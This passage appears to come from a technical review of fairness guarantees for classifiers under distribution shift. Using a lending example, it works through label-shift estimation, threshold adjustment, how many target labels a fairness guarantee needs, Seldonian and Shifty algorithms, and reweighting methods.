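The source estimates of TPR and FPR contain errors too. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) derives confidence intervals that account for error from both the source and target samples. Suppose the lender has labels for 500 repayers and 500 defaulters from group 2 in the source, and 1,000 unlabelled applicants from group 2 in the target. The paper's formula gives an interval for the base rate of about 0.23 to 0.37. With unlimited target applicants, the interval would narrow only to about 0.26 to 0.34, because the limited number of source labels would still limit precision. In experiments on five data sets, the 95% intervals contained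 the true base rate at least 95% of the time in every setting but one, where they contained it 94% of the time.

The other common estimator is expectation-maximisation (EM), which Saerens and colleagues adapted to this problem in 2002. EM uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions. It starts from the source base rate, averages the probabilities over the target sample to get a new base rate, adjusts each person's probability to match, and repeats.

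For the lender's group 2, the first average is 0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.428. This equals the base rate under covariate shift because the first step uses the source probabilities unchanged. The next two steps give 0.383 and 0.354, and the sequence converges to 0.30.

EM depends on calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the people to whom the model gives a probability of 0.8 are positive. Asiaee and Aryan recommend EM when the source model is well calibrated and BBSE when it may not be. In their experiments, the two methods gave almost identical results.

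The same estimated base rate can be compatible with different error rates, and so with different equalized odds gaps. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, shows that each step of EM brings the feature distribution predicted by label shift closer to the target's actual one, but that the two may never match. Under certain conditions, adding a covariate shift makes them match exactly without changing the estimated base rate. The TPR is the same as in the source under pure label shift, but the added covariate shift changes the positives' features, so the TPR may change too.

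### Restoring demographic parity with new thresholds

Asiaee and Aryan combine these steps in an algorithm they call TAP-GPPS. It begins with a calibrated source model and estimates each group's target base rate by EM or BBSE. It then corrects each person's probability:

target odds = source odds × target base-rate odds / source base-rate odds

A group 2 applicant with x = 1 has odds of 4 in the source and 4 × 3/7 ≈ 1.71 in the target.

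The algorithm next tries a range of acceptance rates. For each one it searches for the threshold in each group that produces that rate, raising the threshold if it accepts too many people and lowering it if it accepts too few. Finally it picks the acceptance rate with the lowest estimated error, provided the gap is within the designer's tolerance. It can estimate the error without target labels because TPR and FPR transfer from the source:

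group error = base rate × (1 − TPR) + (1 − base rate) × FPR

TAP-GPPS was tested on the Adult data set, which has about 48,000 census records with income as the label and gender as the sensitive attribute. The records were resampled to create targets with different base rates. With target base rates of 0.15 and 0.40, the unadapted model had a demographic parity gap of 0.189 and an accuracy of 0.846. TAP-GPPS reduced the gap to 0.013, but accuracy fell to 0.821.

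The loss in accuracy depended on how far apart the base rates were. With base rates of 0.20 and 0.25, adaptation reduced the gap from 0.149 to 0.004 and accuracy only from 0.855 to 0.850. With base rates of 0.08 and 0.45, it reduced the gap from 0.216 to 0.006, and accuracy after adaptation was 0.806.

The resampling kept the distribution of features the same within each combination of group and label, so the assumption of label shift within groups held by construction. The Adult results therefore show that the algorithm works when its assumption holds, but they are not evidence that real populations change this way.

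On artificial data, Asiaee and Aryan also tried setting the thresholds without correcting the probabilities, which did almost as well as the full algorithm. The unadapted model had a gap of 0.106. Thresholds without the correction reduced it to 0.023, and the full algorithm reduced it to 0.020. That difference of 0.003 is much smaller than the standard deviations across repeated runs (0.016 and 0.013), and both methods had an accuracy of 0.810.

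This is because the correction multiplies everyone's odds in a group by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. If both methods accept the top 40% of a group, they accept the same people. The correction changes the estimated error, which affects only the choice of acceptance rate. A designer who has already chosen an acceptance rate, perhaps because the number of places is fixed, can achieve demographic parity without estimating base rates or assuming label shift.

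The new thresholds also widened other fairness gaps. On the artificial data, the equalized odds gap rose from 0.029 to about 0.15 and the predictive parity gap from 0.144 to about 0.23. The lender's error rates would also diverge between groups under label shift. Accepting 120 more group 2 applicants at random raises that group's TPR from 0.80 to 0.84 and its FPR from 0.20 to 0.35, while group 1's rates stay at 0.80 and 0.20. When base rates differ, an informative classifier with equal error rates has unequal acceptance rates, so equalising one set of rates leaves the other unequal.

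### Identifying broader shifts

Three papers from 2025 show that unlabelled data can sometimes identify more complicated changes. None of them measures fairness gaps, but their results have consequences for error rates.

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, assume that the base rate can change differently across values of some chosen features, while the remaining features keep the same distribution given those features and the label. If the only chosen feature is the sensitive attribute, this is label shift within groups. In their example, a disease affects 20% of younger people and 40% of older people in the source, and 10% and 50% in the target. If the two age groups are the same size, the overall rate is 30% in both domains, so a method that estimates only the overall rate detects no change. They model the base rate as a function of the chosen features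 and estimate it with a version of EM.

If the chosen features include age as well as the sensitive attribute, a group's overall TPR can change even though it is constant at each age. Suppose a model detects the disease in 90% of older patients who have it and 70% of younger ones. If half the group's sick patients are older, its TPR is 80%. If only a fifth are, it is 74%. Equalized odds is therefore no longer guaranteed to transfer unchanged, but the estimated base rates at each age and the ages of the target patients are enough to calculate the new TPR.

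In Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, the features of positives and negatives may change too, as long as both change by the same factor h(x) at every x:

Pₜ(x | y) = h(x) × Pₛ(x | y)

Their motivating example is that the symptoms of known diseases may have changed after the COVID-19 pandemic. They prove that source labels and unlabelled target data determine both h and the target base rates if every class is present in the target and the classes' features differ enough.

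This could affect fairness. Suppose a group's members have low, middle or high credit scores. In the source, 20% of repayers have low scores, 30% middle and 50% high, while the shares for defaulters are 50%, 30% and 20%. In the target, the shares are 24%, 16% and 60% for repayers, and 60%, 16% and 24% for defaulters. Middle scores have become rarer by the same factor in both classes. If a rule accepts only people with high scores, its TPR rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and its FPR from 0.2 to 0.24. We can work out both changes without target labels.

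For the lender with one binary feature, this broader assumption reduces to label shift. Each class's shares must still add up to 1, which gives two equations for the two values of h, and the only solution is h = 1 for both.

Another difficulty arises when one combination of group and label is missing from the source. For example, a hospital's records might contain no sick patients from group 2. The model's FPR for group 2 is known to be 0.2, but nobody can estimate its TPR from the source. In the target, the model flags 38% of the group. If 30% of the group are sick, the TPR is 0.8, but if half are sick, it is (0.38 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.56.

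Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025) show how to recover the predictions for such a group in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*. They assume that the features for each combination of group and label have the same distribution in both domains. They also need an anchor set, a region of feature space that contains some of the group's healthy patients but none of its sick ones. If this region contains 10% of the group's healthy patients in the source and 7% of all the group's patients in the target, then 70% of the group's target patients must be healthy. Subtracting the healthy patients' contribution from the group's feature distribution in the target then gives the feature distribution of the sick patients, after rescaling.

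Ying and colleagues tested their method on 11,788 photographs of birds, where the label was waterbird or landbird and the background served as the sensitive attribute. They removed every waterbird on a water background from the source data. In most settings their method was more accurate than using the source model unchanged or assuming ordinary label shift. It could do worse than both when another combination of label and background also became very rare.

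### Whether the data can test the assumption

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) concludes that assumptions such as covariate shift and label shift cannot be verified without target labels. However, unlabelled data can refute only one of these two assumptions.

Unlabelled target data cannot refute covariate shift as long as overlap holds. In a construction Tasche describes, each person in the target population has the same chance of a positive label as someone with the same features in the source. Whatever the target distribution of features, this population fits the unlabelled data exactly and satisfies covariate shift.

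Label shift is more restrictive because, within each group, the target scores must be a mixture of the scores of the source positives and the source negatives. Vaz and colleagues test this statistically by finding the mixture closest to the target scores and comparing the remaining distance with the distances that arise by chance in simulated data.

With a single yes-or-no feature, the test has little power. Under label shift, the acceptance rate is a mixture of the FPR of 0.2 and the TPR of 0.8, so any rate between them passes, including the lender's 0.38. A rate of 0.15 in a large sample would be evidence against label shift. The test has more power with a detailed score, and in four simulated settings it usually detected violations that changed the overall distribution of scores.

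But a population can pass the test and still violate label shift. Vaz and colleagues give the example of a target in which the negatives now look exactly like the positives. In the lender's case, 80% of group 2's defaulters would now have x = 1, the same share as its repayers. The acceptance rate would be 0.8, and BBSE would estimate that everyone in the group will repay. Equalized odds would appear to still hold, but the group's FPR would have risen from 0.2 to 0.8. The swapped clouds of points described earlier would also pass the test.

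Lipton and colleagues also propose a test that compares the model's predictions in the source and the target. The test assumes label shift and checks whether the base rates have changed, so a positive result is not evidence that label shift holds.

In experiments by Han and colleagues, how well source thresholds worked depended on the type of shift. When they created a pure label shift, the thresholds kept reliability close to the intended level for every class. On real changes in images and in recordings of human actions, the thresholds sometimes helped and sometimes failed badly for particular classes, even when average reliability looked good.

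Target labels can help decide between the explanations, even if they arrive slowly. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) considers a practitioner who has too little unlabelled data to estimate the shift but has a candidate correction, perhaps from a regulator or from knowledge of the field. The practitioner can then use labels that arrive one at a time to check the correction.

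Once the new loans fall due, the lender can use the repayment rate among accepted applicants in group 2 to tell label shift (63%) from covariate shift (80%). That rate will hardly help it tell covariate shift from the concept shift in the table (79%), although the TPR gap is 0.09 under covariate shift and 0.20 under concept shift. These two shifts differ mainly in the share of rejected applicants who would repay, 20% under covariate shift and 32% under concept shift. To tell them apart, the lender would need labels for rejected applicants, which means lending to some of them.

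## How many target labels a fairness guarantee takes

Suppose the lender picks some applicants at random from each group, lends to all of them regardless of what the model recommends, and waits for the loans to fall due. It then has a labelled random sample of each group in the target population and can measure the model's true positive rates by counting. The count uses no source data, so it needs no assumption about how the population has changed. The only remaining uncertainty is sampling error, which depends on how many labels the lender collects.

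### An interval for the gap

A group's estimated TPR is the share of its labelled repayers whom the model accepts. With n repayers, the variance of this estimate is TPR × (1 − TPR) / n. The two groups are separate samples, so their variances add, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is

estimated gap ± 1.96 × √(TPR₁(1 − TPR₁)/n₁ + TPR₂(1 − TPR₂)/n₂)

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that intervals of this kind are accurate in large samples for many fairness criteria built from counts of predictions and true labels.

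If both TPRs are 0.8 and the lender has 50 repayers per group, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.32/50) ≈ 0.16. An observed gap of zero would then be compatible with a true gap of 0.15 in either direction. To reduce the margin to 0.05, the lender needs

n = 0.32 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 492 repayers per group

The lender has to label many more than 492 applicants to find 492 repayers, because defaulters don't count towards the TPR. It needs about 984 labelled applicants at a base rate of 0.5, and about 1,640 at a base rate of 0.3. If group 2 makes up a tenth of all applicants and the lender samples without regard to group, it has to label about 16,400 people to get 1,640 from group 2. Sampling each group separately avoids this and does not bias the TPRs, since each one is calculated within a single group.

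The labels also cost money. If label shift is the right explanation for group 2, the model would have refused about 1,017 of those 1,640 applicants, and about 918 of the 1,017 would default.

Telling label shift from covariate shift takes fewer labels. The TPR gap is zero under label shift and 0.09 under covariate shift, where the TPRs are 0.8 and 0.71. Estimating the gap with a margin of error of 0.09 takes about 174 repayers per group. But with that many, if the true gap is 0.09, the estimate falls below 0.09 about half the time, and the interval then includes zero. To detect the gap four times out of five, the lender needs about 355 repayers per group.

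The repayment rate among accepted applicants separates the same two explanations with far fewer labels. About 60 accepted applicants from group 2 are enough for the same reliability, although this rate cannot rule out the concept shift in the earlier table.

All these figures rely on a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality avoids it and holds for any sample size and any TPR. With n labelled repayers in each group,

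P(the estimated gap is wrong by more than m) ≤ 2 × exp(−n × m²)

For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, n is about 1,476, three times the earlier figure. It is larger partly because the inequality has to allow for a TPR of 0.5, where the variance is greatest.

| Repayers labelled per group | Margin, normal approximation | Margin, Hoeffding | Applicants labelled per group at base rate 0.5 | At base rate 0.3 |
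|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 100 | 167 |
| 174 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 348 | 580 |
| 492 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 984 | 1,640 |
| 1,476 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 2,952 | 4,920 |

The normal margins in the table assume a TPR of 0.8 in both groups.

### Groups with only a few labels

The normal approximation is least reliable in small groups, especially when the estimated rate is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the model accepted all 10 labelled repayers in a small group. The formula gives a variance of 1 × 0 / 10 = 0, even though 10 people are too few to establish the group's TPR exactly.

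Ferrara and colleagues therefore choose the test by group size. For demographic parity, they count the accepted and rejected people in the group and in the rest of the sample. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the normal interval. Otherwise they use a Bayesian calculation. They start by treating every acceptance rate as equally likely, update on the counts, and simulate the gaps that remain plausible. They extend both tests to equal opportunity by counting only people whose true label is positive. For the group in which all 10 repayers were accepted, the Bayesian calculation puts the TPR between 0.72 and 1 with 95% probability.

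In their census data, the normal interval was misleadingly narrow for a group with only two members in the test sample. The interval for that group's gap in acceptance rates ran from −0.204 to −0.192, while the Bayesian interval ran from −0.19 to 0.49. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data many times to see how much the estimate varies, gave the same false precision as the normal interval. For a group of 1,522 people, the normal and Bayesian intervals nearly agreed, at −0.130 to −0.097 and −0.127 to −0.097.

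Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. When a model refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the test can detect that the model disadvantages it.

### Seldonian learning

These tests look for evidence of unfairness, so a small sample will often show no violation simply because it is small. A guarantee requires evidence that the gap is within the tolerance. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), built learning algorithms around this requirement and called them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must satisfy

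P(it returns a classifier whose gap exceeds ε) ≤ δ

The algorithm splits the labelled data in two. It uses one part to search for a candidate classifier that is accurate and looks likely to pass the test that follows. It uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's gap, with Student's t-test or Hoeffding's inequality. It returns the candidate if the bound is at most ε, and "no solution found" otherwise.

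Suppose the tolerance is 0.10, the failure probability is 5%, and a candidate's estimated TPR gap on the test part is 0.02. A one-sided 95% bound adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. With 100 repayers per group and TPRs near 0.8, the bound is 0.02 + 0.093 = 0.113, which exceeds the tolerance, so the algorithm returns no solution. With 200 repayers per group, the bound falls to 0.02 + 0.066 = 0.086, and the same candidate passes.

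The 5% applies to the whole procedure, and "no solution" counts as a success, so the 5% is not the chance that a returned classifier is unfair. If every available classifier had a gap above 0.10, the algorithm could still return one for up to 5% of the data sets it might receive, and every classifier it returned would be unfair.

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on 43,303 students at a Brazilian university, predicting grades in the first three semesters from nine entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work, reports that the average errors for men and women differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept this difference within 0.05 points and never returned "no solution" in this test.

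A second experiment predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five fairness criteria that included demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Over 250 trials, only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five at the 5% failure level. Two established fair-learning methods, including Fairlearn, which implements the approach of Agarwal and colleagues, each violated at least one. The Seldonian algorithms needed enough data before they returned a solution. According to UMass, they can also fail to find one because the user's criteria conflict, which more data cannot fix.

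These experiments drew training and test data from the same population. But the guarantee comes entirely from the second part of the data, so the candidate can come from anywhere, including the source domain. A lender adapting to a new population with few target labels can therefore keep its source classifier as the candidate and use every target label for the test. In the example above, getting 200 repayers per group would take about 400 labelled applicants from group 1 and 667 from group 2. Training on some of the target labels might produce a better candidate, but it would leave fewer labels to show that it is fair.

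### Shifty: group proportions instead of target labels

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) gives a Seldonian guarantee that requires no individual data from the target. To use its algorithms, called Shifty, the user must specify how one demographic attribute will be distributed in the target, giving either the exact proportions or a range for each.

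The problem is hard because the attribute whose proportions change can differ from the sensitive attribute. Changing only the sizes of two groups leaves the gap between their TPRs the same, but changing the mix of people within each group can alter it. Suppose a model has a TPR of 0.8 for both men and women in group 1, but 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women in group 2. If half of group 2's repayers are women, its TPR is 0.70 and the gap is 0.10. If three-quarters are women, its TPR is 0.65 and the gap is 0.15.

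Shifty assumes that, within each category of the demographic attribute, features, labels and sensitive attributes have the same joint distribution in the target as in the source. In the example, women who apply in the target must resemble women who applied in the source, and the same must hold for men. The algorithm can then reweight labelled source data to match the target proportions and calculate the upper bound from the weighted sample. If the user gave only ranges for the proportions, the algorithm searches those ranges for the highest bound and returns the candidate only if that bound is within the tolerance.

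This method uses source labels instead of target labels, but weighting them reduces the effective sample size. If half of 200 source repayers are women, but three-quarters of target repayers are, the weights are 0.5 for men and 1.5 for women, and the effective sample size falls to 160. A wide range of possible target proportions makes it harder for a candidate classifier to pass, because it has to be fair at the least favourable proportions in the range.

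Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on census records of Black and white Americans. The label was income above $50,000, race was the sensitive attribute, and the proportion of men and women changed. They also tested it on the Brazilian student data, with sex as the sensitive attribute and a changing racial mix. The constraints were demographic parity and disparate impact, which both compare acceptance rates. Earlier methods sometimes returned models that were unfair after the shift, while Shifty's models stayed within the constraints. Shifty rarely returned "no solution" and, given enough training data, lost no accuracy on the census task.

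The researchers created each target by resampling a fixed population, which guaranteed that the assumption held. Taturyan and colleagues have since tested a related assumption on real differences between states. They trained a classifier on census data from California so that its overall acceptance rate would stay constant whatever the population's racial make-up, then applied it to 11 other states. It stayed closer to the intended rate than the methods they compared it with, but its rate still varied somewhat from state to state, which is consistent with the states differing in more than racial make-up. Differences of this kind would violate Shifty's assumption and so invalidate its guarantee, and group proportions alone would not reveal them.

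### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled cases

A lender with 200 labels and 20,000 unlabelled applicants can use both to train a fair classifier. Under equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups, the most accurate classifier estimates each person's probability of a positive label and applies a separate threshold to each group. *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2019) builds on this result with a method that learns the probabilities from labelled data and sets the thresholds with unlabelled data.

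Unlabelled data can help set the thresholds because, once the probabilities are known, a group's TPR is a ratio of two sums:

TPR = sum of probabilities over accepted people / sum of probabilities over everyone

For group 2, the TPR is 0.71 using the probabilities under covariate shift (0.8 for x = 1 and 0.2 for x = 0) and 0.80 using those under label shift (0.63 and 0.10). The method therefore needs labels to determine which probabilities are right. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the classifier's error and TPR gap approach those of the best fair classifier as both samples grow. This guarantee is weaker than a Seldonian bound because it doesn't limit the gap at a given sample size. It also requires both samples to come from the population where the lender will use the classifier.

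*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) measures the fairness gap of an existing model using both labelled and unlabelled cases. It uses the labelled cases to estimate how the model's scores relate to true labels in each group, with a Bayesian model that lets the estimate for a group with few labels draw on data from the other groups. It then applies these relationships to the unlabelled cases to produce a range of plausible values for the gap. On several standard data sets, this method had lower error than using the labelled cases alone. The gain depends on modelling the relationship between scores and labels well, because more unlabelled data will not correct a mistake there.

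Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for such mistakes. It averages the model's predictions over the unlabelled sample, then adds the average difference between labels and predictions in the labelled sample. Suppose the lender labels 100 applicants from group 2, of whom 42 happen to have x = 1 and 32 repay. The source probabilities average 0.428 over all group 2 applicants and 0.452 over these 100. The corrected base rate is

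0.428 + (0.320 − 0.452) = 0.296

The labelled sample contained slightly too many applicants with x = 1, and the correction removes most of the effect. Label shift makes the source probabilities wrong, but the correction still works because the labelled cases measure the average error. To estimate a TPR, the lender can apply the same correction to the share of applicants who are accepted repayers and the share who are repayers, then divide the first by the second.

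The number of labels this saves depends on how good the predictions are. With unlimited unlabelled applicants and the source probabilities, the lender would need about 1,415 labelled applicants from group 2 instead of 1,640 for the same precision, a saving of 14%. With correct probabilities, it would need about 1,306, a saving of 20%. The savings are small because a single binary feature predicts repayment poorly. A model with more informative features could save more.

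### When the guarantee fails

Every calculation based on target labels assumes that the lender chose whom to label at random. If the lender has labels only for people the model accepted, every labelled repayer was accepted, so the measured TPR is 1 in both groups and the measured gap is zero, whatever the true gap is.

To save on bad loans, the lender could instead lend to everyone the model accepts and to a random tenth of the people it rejects, and count each labelled person from the rejected group ten times. Out of 1,000 group 2 applicants under label shift, this means 62 extra loans, of which about 6 would be repaid. The estimated TPR would be correct on average but much less precise. With so few repayers in the rejected group, it could easily fall anywhere between 0.7 and 0.95. Delay can also make a sample unrepresentative, because loans that fall due this year went to earlier applicants,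 who may differ from current ones.

Random sampling does not correct biased labels. Suppose group 2 has 300 repayers, of whom the model accepts 240, and the lender's records wrongly list half of the other 60 as defaulters. The measured TPR is 240/270 = 0.89. A model with equal TPRs of 0.8 then appears to favour group 2 by 0.09, and collecting more labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The bias arises because the errors fall only on rejected repayers. If accepted repayers were mislabelled at the same rate, the measured TPR would not change.

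Testing several candidates on the same labels raises the chance that an unfair one passes. Suppose a designer tests 20 sets of thresholds on one labelled sample, and all of them have true gaps just above the tolerance. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Tests on the same people are correlated, which usually lowers this figure, but it can still be far above 5%. A Seldonian algorithm avoids the problem by choosing its candidate before using the test data, but the problem returns if the algorithm is run again on the same test data after a "no solution" result.

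The designer can use fresh labels for each attempt, or plan for 20 attempts and allow each a failure probability of 0.25%. Under the second option, the bound adds 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.645, so keeping the same margin takes about 2.9 times as many labels. The designer must also fix the number of labels in advance. A lender that recalculates the bound after every repayment and stops when the result looks good needs a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checking.

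## Experiments without target labels: reweighting and worst-case training

Lending at random to collect labels is expensive, and a lender entering a new market may have to set its thresholds before any loan there falls due. It can still train on its old labels and adjust for what it knows about the new applicants. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers tried several ways of doing this, nearly all under some form of covariate shift. In most experiments, they hid the target labels during training and used them only to evaluate the classifier.

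### Labels for people a past policy selected

A lender's old labels cover only the people it chose to lend to. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) study classifiers made fair on such records and then applied to everyone. They use the term "residual unfairness" for the fairness gap that reappears.

Suppose each group has 400 applicants who would repay, 200 with high credit scores and 200 with middling ones. The past lender approved all of them in group 1. In group 2 it approved everyone with a high score but only 50 of the 200 with middling scores, so its records contain 250 repayers. A new rule that accepts only applicants with high scores has a true TPR of 0.5 in both groups. The TPR computed from the records is also 0.5 for group 1, but it is 200/250 = 0.8 for group 2.

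A designer who equalises the recorded rates at 0.5 would reject three in eight of group 2's high scorers at random. Group 2's real TPR then falls to 0.5 × 5/8 ≈ 0.31. The adjustment creates a gap of 0.19 that disadvantages the group the past lender treated more harshly.

Kallus and Zhou prove that past screening can account for this direction. If screening left group 1's recorded positives with lower scores than in the whole population, and group 2's with higher scores, no equal-opportunity classifier fitted to the records favours group 2, and at least one disadvantages it. A second theorem covers the more common case where screening raised scores in both groups, but more in one.

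If the lender kept every application, it can correct the rates as described earlier for selectively labelled data, by weighting each recorded person by one over their chance of approval. Each middling-score repayer in group 2 then counts four times, and the TPR becomes 200 / (200 + 50 × 4) = 0.5. The designer sets each group's threshold from the corrected rates. In a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants where approval depended only on recorded features, thresholds set from the raw records were always stricter on the disadvantaged group than thresholds set from the weighted records.

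Kallus and Zhou's real-world example is New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. The records include only people whom officers stopped. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression to predict whether a search would find a weapon, and imagined the police using it to decide whom to stop. They adjusted one version for equal opportunity, so that innocent people of every race would have the same chance of a wrongful stop, and another for equalized odds. To estimate the effect citywide, they weighted the records so that each combination of precinct and race matched its share of New York's population, capping the weights at 10.

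| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Equal opportunity, in the records | Equal opportunity, citywide | Equalized odds, in the records | Equalized odds, citywide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |

White residents have the lowest citywide rate under both rules. But nobody has labels for people the police never searched, so the citywide figures are estimates. They rest on the strong assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, the other features have the same distribution among residents as among people stopped. Those features include 30 possible reasons for suspicion, and most pedestrians presumably gave officers none of them. The sizes of the gaps are therefore uncertain.

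### Weights when the sensitive attribute is missing

Many data sets, unlike the police records, do not include race. In *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019) consider a company that knows people's groups in only one of the two domains. Their criterion is a version of demographic parity that requires each group to have the same average score.

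When only the source records the attribute, their method starts from ordinary importance weights ω(x). It then looks for the closest set of weights w that makes the groups' base rates nearly equal:

minimise the sum of |w − ω(x)| over source people, subject to weighted base rates within δ of each other

Each group's share of the total weight must also stay the same as under ω. Scores usually follow base rates, so a model trained on the reweighted data should give the groups similar average scores.

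When only the target records the attribute, the second method measures the gap there directly:

minimise source loss weighted by ω + λ × squared differences between the target groups' average scores

To lower this total, the algorithm trains a model, calculates how a small change in each person's training weight would affect the total, adjusts the weights accordingly and trains again.

Coston and colleagues tested both methods on a US health survey and on mobile-money loans in East Africa. In the survey, the model predicted whether a person's annual healthcare costs would exceed the median. The source was people earning under $21,000 and the target was everyone else, with four groups defined by race and sex. The loan data were modelled on a real lender's records, with one country as the source, another as the target, and groups defined by age and sex. AUC is the chance that a model scores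 a random positive case above a random negative one. Each gap is the largest difference in acceptance rate between any two groups, in percentage points.

| Training method | Health costs: AUC | Health costs: gap | Loans: AUC | Loans: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data, no adaptation | 0.799 | 30.2 | 0.642 | 8.1 |
| Importance weights only | 0.786 | 21.1 | 0.639 | 7.2 |
| Source data reweighted for fairness only | 0.799 | 18.5 | 0.640 | 7.7 |
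| Attribute known in source | 0.788 | 14.3 | 0.630 | 3.3 |
| Attribute known in target | 0.708 | 3.4 | 0.639 | 4.4 |
| Trained on target labels, no fairness step | 0.800 | 27.7 | 0.658 | 14.5 |

The smallest gap in the health data came with a large loss of accuracy, because Coston and colleagues set λ very high to see how far the gap could fall. On the loan data, a larger λ did not help. The last row shows that target labels alone do not improve demographic parity, since a model that accurately predicts real differences in outcomes will reproduce them.

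Only these two shifts in this group of experiments follow existing divisions between populations, and covariate shift was not guaranteed to hold in either. For the second method, a violation would mainly harm accuracy, because the method measures its fairness gap on real people from the target population, using a criterion that doesn't involve their labels.

### Training against the worst plausible labels

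Equal opportunity does involve labels, so Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, train against the worst labels the target might plausibly have. They also wanted to avoid the instability of importance weights. They set up a game between a classifier P, which gives each person a probability of a positive label, and an adversary Q, which chooses the label probabilities that make P perform worst:

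minimise over P, maximise over Q: log loss on the target + μ × difference in true positive rates

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that P assigned to the label that occurred, so it is large when P is confident and wrong. Q supplies the labels in both terms because the true labels are missing.

On the source data, Q's labels must reproduce certain averages of features and labels, such as the average of income counted only for repayers. On the target data, they must give each group a plausible number of positives, which Rezaei and colleagues estimate with a first version of the model that ignores fairness.

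Without the fairness term, the solution has a simple form:

log-odds of a positive label = Pₛ(x, a) / Pₜ(x, a) × linear score

The linear score is a weighted sum of features, as in logistic regression. Suppose an applicant's score is 2. If such applicants are equally common in the source and the target, the predicted probability is 0.88. If they are ten times rarer in the source than in the target, the log-odds shrink from 2 to 0.2 and the probability falls to 0.55.

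The caution comes from the constraints on Q, which are averages over the source. Applicants who are rare in the source barely affect those averages, so Q can assign them almost any labels. The worst case for P is a coin flip, and the best response is to predict 50%. This avoids confident mistakes about these applicants, but the lender still has to accept or refuse them. If they make up most of group 2, the model will barely separate the group's repayers from its defaulters.

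The fairness guarantee also depends on Q. The algorithm searches for the μ at which the expected gap in true positive rates is zero according to Q's labels, and the real gap may differ.

Rezaei and colleagues tested their method on four small data sets: COMPAS, German credit records, a survey of drug use and a set of heart-rhythm records. They drew source and target samples from different parts of the range of the first principal component, the direction in which people's features varied most. They repeated this ten times at each of three strengths of shift. Their method had the smallest average equal opportunity gap in 11 of the 12 combinations of data set and strength. The alternatives included Hardt and colleagues' group thresholds and a fair logistic regression, with and without importance weights. Their method had the lowest error on the drug data, but on COMPAS its error was higher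 than that of some alternatives.

The density ratio in the formula is hard to estimate when the data has many features. Rezaei and colleagues estimated it from only the first two principal components, and their sampling had created the shift along the first. A designer facing a real shift would not know which components to use.

### Rewarding confidence on a few target cases

Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, assume that the designer has just 50 unlabelled target cases, too few to estimate densities well. Their training objective is

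source loss + λ₁ × weighted entropy on target cases + λ₂ × distance between the groups' representations

The last term pushes the model to represent the two groups' target members alike, which requires no labels. Entropy measures how unsure the model is about a person, and is highest at a predicted probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. Each person's entropy has a weight of exp(−r), where r is the ratio Pₛ/Pₜ from the previous formula. The weight is 0.90 for someone ten times rarer in the source than in the target, 0.37 for someone equally common in both, and 0.05 for someone three times as common in the source. A second small network learns r during training, so the method needs no separate density estimate.

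This training therefore makes predictions more confident for the same people whose predictions Rezaei and colleagues' method moves towards 50%. The justification is a theorem that the target loss is at most the source loss plus ε times the weighted entropy, provided that no label's true probability exceeds ε times the probability the model assigns to it.

That condition can fail for people unlike anyone in the source, where it matters most. Suppose such a person's true probability of a positive label is 0.5. If the model predicts 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 and ε can be 1. If it predicts 0.99, the entropy falls to 0.06, but ε must be at least 50, because the model gives a probability of 0.01 to a label whose true probability is 0.5. The person's contribution to the bound therefore rises from 0.69 to 2.8. Training keeps ε fixed as the setting λ₁, so it accounts only for the fall in entropy. Havaldar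 and colleagues checked the condition by comparing models trained on each domain and found few ratios above 5, but they compared them on held-out people from the source.

They also claim to avoid the variance of importance weights. The error bound for an importance-weighted loss grows with the largest weight and the variance of the weights. Their bound includes neither, because exp(−r) never exceeds 1. But under covariate shift, an importance-weighted loss with correct weights equals the target loss on average, while weighted entropy only helps to estimate an upper limit on it. Their bound also depends on the number of target cases. With 50 cases, λ₁ = 1 and δ = 0.05, one term alone is 0.58, for losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

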